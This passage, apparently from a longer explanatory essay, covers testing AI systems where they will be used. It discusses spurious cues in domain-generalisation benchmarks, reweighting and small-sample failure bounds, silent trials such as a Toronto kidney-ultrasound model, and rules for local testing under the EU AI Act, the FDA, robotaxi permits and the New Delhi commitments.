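At home, the tube model correctly classifies 450 patients with a collapsed lung and 475 patients without one. At the third hospital, it misses 450 of the 500 patients with a collapsed lung, including nearly all of those who still need treatment.

If a model follows the tube in a randomly chosen share $w$ of cases and the lung in the rest, its accuracy in percent is $85 + 7.5w$ at home and $85 - 32.5w$ at the third hospital. Across such models, each point gained at home comes with a loss of about 4.3 points at the third hospital. At the second hospital, accuracy is $85 + 2.5w$, so models that do better at home also do better there. A researcher who tested only at the second hospital might therefore conclude that relying on the tube was harmless.

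Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that in many popular test collections, as in the second hospital, the misleading cues still work, so these collections can't test whether a model depends on those cues. The paper derives the conditions under which a change of setting exposes that dependence, and shows that when they hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading collections it audited still showed accuracy on the line.

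This is a good reason not to treat the line as proof that a model has learned the right thing. The line is still useful, because home accuracy is a fair guide if the next hospital resembles the second one. But a developer may not know which kind of hospital comes next. Studying only collections without a line wouldn't show how common the third kind is either.

An average can also hide a reversal within one hospital. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy at home and accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for X-rays on which this relationship reversed, and it found 55,000, about 77% of the fifth collection, with a correlation of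 −0.60.

Both correlations can be true at once. Suppose a model that does better at home scores 78% on those X-rays and 90% on the remaining 23%, while a weaker model scores 80% and 50%. The first model averages 81% and the weaker one 73%, although the first does slightly worse for most patients.

The pattern also held for models that the algorithm hadn't used in its search, and choosing the X-rays that models most often got wrong didn't produce it. This suggests that the algorithm didn't find a reversal merely because it was built to search for one. The size of the reversed group varied greatly between collections and was as low as 6% in a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. That is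 possible, but a correlation of −0.60 is only a tendency across many models and doesn't establish that the best became the worst.

### Adjusting home results to new users

A developer who knows how the new users differ can adjust the home results before relying on them. Reweighting gives each home case more or less weight, depending on how common its kind is in the new place:

$$\hat F_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_{k(i)}}{h_{k(i)}}\, y_i$$

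Here $y_i$ is 1 if the system failed on case $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $k(i)$ is the kind of case. That kind's share of all cases is $h$ at home and $u$ in the new place. The method works only if every kind of case in the new place also occurs at home and the system fails on it equally often in both.

Suppose a robotaxi fails on 1 in 1,000 trips in dry weather and 4 in 1,000 in rain. At home, 90% of trips are dry and 10% are rainy, so it fails on 1.3 trips in 1,000. In a new city, 60% are dry, 39% are rainy and 1% meet a flooded road. Reweighting the dry and rainy trips gives $0.6 + 1.56$, or about 2.2 failures per 1,000. But no home trip met a flood, so the weight for floods is $0.01/0$, which is undefined. The true rate could be from about 2.2 per 1,000, if the car handles every flood, to 12.2, if it fails in all of them. More dry and rainy trips at home wouldn't narrow that range.

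A few floods at home would help only a little. If 2 of 10,000 home trips met a flood, each of those trips would count 50 times in the estimate, so one failure on either trip would raise it from about 2.2 to 7.2 failures per 1,000 trips.

The other condition can fail even when the cases look alike, as with two hospitals whose doctors order blood cultures for patients at different levels of risk for sepsis.

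### What a small local test can prove

Suppose a system handles $n$ independent local cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper end of what the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

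| Local cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A system with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing the test without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

Thirty cases can't show that a system is safe, but they are usually enough to reveal a bad one. If a system fails 12% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 30 cases is 98%. Epic's original sepsis alarm missed 67% of cases at Michigan, so 30 patients with sepsis would have been more than enough to reveal a problem. But if 2% of patients have sepsis, a hospital has to follow about 1,500 patients to find 30 cases.

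The formula also requires independent cases. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model on 523 kidney scans, but the scans came from only 150 children. If a model made no mistakes on 523 independent scans, the bound would be 0.6%. If all of a child's scans succeed or fail together, there are really only 150 cases, and the bound is 2%. Between these extremes, a common approximation is

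$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the average number of scans per child and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same child. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 523 scans are worth about 233, and the bound is 1.3%.

### Choosing a few hundred cases

A developer who can test only 300 local cases could draw them at random from real use, which gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. But a kind of case that makes up 5% of use will then appear only about 15 times, and even if all 15 succeed, the failure rate for that kind could plausibly be as high as 18%. Splitting the 300 equally among five kinds gives 60 cases of each, and 60 successes lower that bound to about 5%. The developer can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of use, though less precisely if most use is of one kind.

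The conditions for reweighting can guide the choice of local cases. The developer might use 150 of its 300 local cases to test kinds that rarely or never occur at home, such as flooded roads, and 50 to check that failures on familiar kinds aren't much more common than at home. The other 100 should be random, because nobody can list every kind in advance. By the same 3/n rule, a kind that makes up 3% of local use has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 100 random cases.

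Deciding beforehand how many failures to accept makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when native speakers checked their translations. For Indonesian, they calculated that up to seven serious errors among 254 items would be acceptable, and the reviewers found two. If those items were a random sample, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 2.5%. But the required sample had only about 90 items per language, and the additional items may not have been chosen at random.

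Methods for shortening benchmarks are less useful for this purpose. *Zipbench* (2026) selects a small set of questions that predicts a model's full score to within about 3 percentage points on average. It needs earlier models' results on the whole benchmark, which a clinic testing its first system won't have. An error of 3 points is also too large to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

### Running a system before it acts

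In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a system processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. The developer or the hospital can then compare the system's answers with what happens, without putting anyone at risk from a wrong answer.

Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial in Toronto of a model that examines ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the original test but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining on both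 sets, the model scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

Reweighting by age and side wouldn't have fixed this, and few people planning a local test would have thought to list file formats as kinds of case. A test that counted only missed obstructions would also have passed the broken model, because its failure showed up as false alarms. The model flagged every kidney, so it missed none of the 136 obstructed ones, and the 3/n rule would have put its miss rate below about 2%.

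Silent trials can also show how much of a system's use falls outside what it was tested on. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording how often a model is applied to patients it doesn't support, along with missing data and delays. A hospital can use the same trial to set an alarm threshold, since the threshold for sepsis differed greatly from site to site.

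But a silent test can't show how people will respond to a system. It wouldn't have revealed that Thai patients struggled to reach a second clinic, or that Kenyan clinicians left red alerts unresolved. It also reveals less about a system whose actions change what happens next. A driving program running silently, like a planner tested on recordings, never has to recover from its own mistakes.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that healthcare has no formal guidance on how to conduct silent trials and that researchers use inconsistent terms for them.

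## Laws and rules that ask for testing where a system will be used

Most of the local tests described so far were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risk of its uses, will require developers of some systems to take account of where those systems will operate.

### What the AI Act requires

The duty covers "high-risk" systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as biometrics, recruitment, education and migration control. Annex I lists product laws, including the one for medical devices. A police system that searches a database for a face is high-risk, but software that only confirms a traveller's identity at a border gate is not. General-purpose chatbots usually aren't high-risk either.

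Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. The data must also sufficiently represent the people the system is meant for, and the developer must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

Under Article 42(1), according to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting is presumed to meet the duty in Article 10(4). A company selling an eye-screening system to rural Greek clinics, for example, could describe the clinics, their patients and their cameras, then show that its training and test images came from similar clinics.

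The Act doesn't make clear how closely the data must match the setting where a system will be used. The images in Google's 2019 test came from Thailand, where the system was to be used, but left out unreadable photographs, so they reflected the geographical setting but arguably not the functional one. It is also unclear whether a sepsis alarm's setting under the Act is Europe, one country or one hospital.

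To be presumed to comply with Article 10(4), a system must be trained as well as tested on local data. A company that trained its system in the United States and then tested it on thousands of Greek patients wouldn't qualify, although it would know a lot about how the system performs in Greece. It would have to show in another way that its data met Article 10(4). A company that trained on Greek images and tested on 50 Greek patients might qualify. The presumption covers only the duty to account for the setting, so both companies would still have to meet the Act's separate requirements on representative data and accuracy.

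Developers have considerable control over what they must show, because they define the "intended purpose" on which the duty depends. A developer could declare that its system is only for Danish hospitals. That would be a useful warning to a Greek hospital, but it would also let the developer avoid finding out how the system performs in Greece.

### The postponement

These duties don't apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and delayed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

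| High-risk systems | New start date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance. Standards matter because they could specify what it means for data to reflect a setting, which each developer would otherwise have to guess. For most Annex III systems, the developer also assesses its own compliance, and outside assessors currently have a role only for biometrics.

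An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system anywhere in the EU before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company that starts selling recruitment software to German firms in 2027 could therefore start selling the same software to Greek firms in 2029 without meeting the new data rules, even though the users, their language and the job market would be different.

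The Omnibus also makes some local tests easier. Checking whether software works equally well for different ethnic groups can require sensitive personal data, which EU law restricts. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use the systems, so an employer could run the check on its own applicants. It also lets developers of AI for medical devices and other Annex I products test their systems in real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards.

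### Medical AI in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from and show that the test data represent the intended patients. It also recommends that they report results by characteristics such as age, sex and race, and describe any plan to monitor performance after approval. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a system's data, results and limits.

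The guidance will be non-binding even when final, and the FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of documents it will publish if resources permit. An individual hospital also can't learn which alarm threshold to use from tests at a representative set of sites, as Epic's revised sepsis model showed.

Hospitals may need to tune a device after approval. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The plan can include adjustments for individual sites, so the manufacturer doesn't have to return to the FDA for each one.

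FDA review doesn't cover every tool, though. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's original sepsis model without it, and the main check on such tools is often the hospital's own review.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI on 17 September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) lists local validation and monitoring among its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* says hospitals should ask sellers how they validated a tool, whether they can validate it locally and how they checked for bias. An article in the medical journal JAMA, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), summarises the guidance as advising hospitals to test on local data and audit regularly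 for bias.

Hospitals decide how much testing this guidance leads to. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* reports that each organisation may interpret local validation flexibly, to suit its circumstances. That is reasonable for a small hospital with too few sepsis cases for a precise test, but a large hospital could also say it had followed the guidance after only asking the seller a few questions.

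Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that in 2026 CHAI published playbooks on governing AI and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for its responsible use. The certificate recognises hospitals with suitable safeguards and monitoring. It could encourage more local tests, but it certifies a hospital's procedures, not the accuracy of any particular alarm.

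### Permission to run a robotaxi

Cars are largely outside the AI Act's data rules because they belong to a part of Annex I whose products are, for most purposes, subject only to their own safety laws. A robotaxi developer therefore doesn't yet have a direct duty under Article 10(4), though the European Parliament and Council expect those safety laws to adopt matching requirements "in due course".

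Elsewhere, the main difference is whether an authority examines the service before it opens or acts after something goes wrong.

| Rules | Approval before launch | What is local about them |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | None | Nothing, since a recall covers every affected car wherever it drives |
| California | State permits for driverless operation and for carrying passengers | The permit covers stated roads and operating conditions |
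| Texas | A state authorisation based largely on the company's own statements | Nothing, since cities can't add their own rules |
| United Kingdom | National authorisation, with local consent for taxi-like pilot services | The authorisation covers stated locations and circumstances |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | One country approves a type of car and the others accept it | The car must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in |

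In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA can investigate defects, collect crash reports and press for recalls, but it doesn't decide whether a company is ready to operate in a particular city, such as San Antonio. States control who may operate on their roads, and they use that power very differently.

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles where and in what conditions the cars will drive, and describe its testing in those conditions. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. Cities can't block these approvals, and in August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise expand in San Francisco over the city's objections.

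Permits also let a state act before a recall. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled its cars in November.

The United Kingdom is building a similar system for the whole country. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services, and a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing body.

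UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads. It is meant to spare manufacturers a separate approval in every country, so it does less to encourage local tests. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft would require manufacturers to present a structured argument that their system is safe and to monitor the system in use.

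Local approval wouldn't necessarily have prevented Waymo's failures. California's permits didn't stop the company's cars from stalling in the San Francisco power cut, and an authority that asked only about rain might have approved a car that drives into floods. Approval works only if someone thinks to ask about the right condition. A recall doesn't require anyone to predict the failure, and it can protect other cities after an accident in one, as when Waymo changed its limits for the whole fleet after the accident in San Antonio. The two approaches are complementary, but only approval can protect the city where a failure would otherwise happen first.

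### The New Delhi commitments on languages

Chatbots have nothing like a city permit. The closest equivalent is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister announced at a summit on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names 11 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek.

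One of the two commitments is to study how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", concerns tests in different languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* (2026) quotes India's technology ministry as saying that companies and governments will develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluating AI in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Companies keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

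The ministry's wording is weaker than Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, which describes it as a clear but non-binding requirement for companies to test their models in many languages. It sets no minimum number of languages and no standard to reach. A company could help build a Hindi benchmark without running its next model on it, or run the model without publishing the score.

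Enforcement is weak too. The minister's speech, in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), gave no timetable or means of oversight. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international voluntary reporting scheme. Companies are at least supposed to publish their findings on AI use by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

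So far, there is little public evidence that the signatories have followed through. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on local evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In July, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents six of the signatories, cited the commitments in its advice on multilingual tests but described coverage as limited. It also noted that MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, plans to extend its AILuminate safety test from English, French and Chinese to Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. These steps are useful, but they don't show that the commitments caused any company to test a model it wouldn't have tested otherwise.

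Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitments could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish results regularly and let outsiders the companies didn't choose run tests. They also want tests that match how people will use a system. Tuberculosis is common in India, for example, so a health test translated from English may leave out questions that many Indian users need answered.

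### Who pays for local testing

Every local test delays a system that may be useful. Thai patients already faced long waits for a specialist, so holding back an accurate eye-screening system would also have harmed them. Such delays do the most harm in places where people have the fewest alternatives, and developers' tests often leave these places out.

Suppose a system has a chance $q$ of doing more harm than good in a new place. If it works, it provides a benefit $B$ each month. If it doesn't, it does net harm $H$ each month until people notice, after $m$ months. A test that takes $d$ months and would reveal the problem is worth the delay if

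$$q\,H\,m > (1-q)\,B\,d.$$

In an invented example, an eye-screening system has a 20% chance of failing in a new region. If it works, it saves four people a month from serious sight loss, and if it fails, it causes five more cases a month. Delaying the system for a two-month test leads to an average of $0.8 \times 4 \times 2 = 6.4$ more cases. The test also prevents an average of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ case for each month that a failure would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The test is therefore worthwhile if people would take more than about six and a half months to notice a failure without it.

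The case for requiring a test depends heavily on how quickly users would notice a fault themselves. People know at once when their phone doesn't recognise them, but a patient whose sepsis alarm never sounded may not know that there was an alarm.

The formula leaves out the price of the test, which matters most in small markets. A developer that pays €300,000 for a test and earns €3 per user will lose money in any market with fewer than 100,000 users. A rule requiring a full test for every language could therefore lead companies to block the smallest languages, leaving their speakers with no chatbot instead of a poorly tested one.

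Governments can reduce that cost by paying for test data that many developers share. At the February summit, India launched BODH, a platform for developers to validate health AI on Indian data while protecting patients' privacy, according to The Asia Group. A gradual launch can also help. Specialists in the Thai trial checked every image that Google's system read, so patients could benefit while the researchers were still testing it. But checking every image requires specialists, and Thailand needed the system because it had so few of them.

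If nobody pays to test a system before launch, it is in effect tested on its users, usually without their knowledge. Rules could at least require developers to disclose the places, languages and groups in which they have tested a system, which would cost little. A hospital could use that list to decide whether to run its own trial. The list would help a Twi speaker much less, because they can't test a chatbot's safeguards themselves and may have no better-tested chatbot to use instead.
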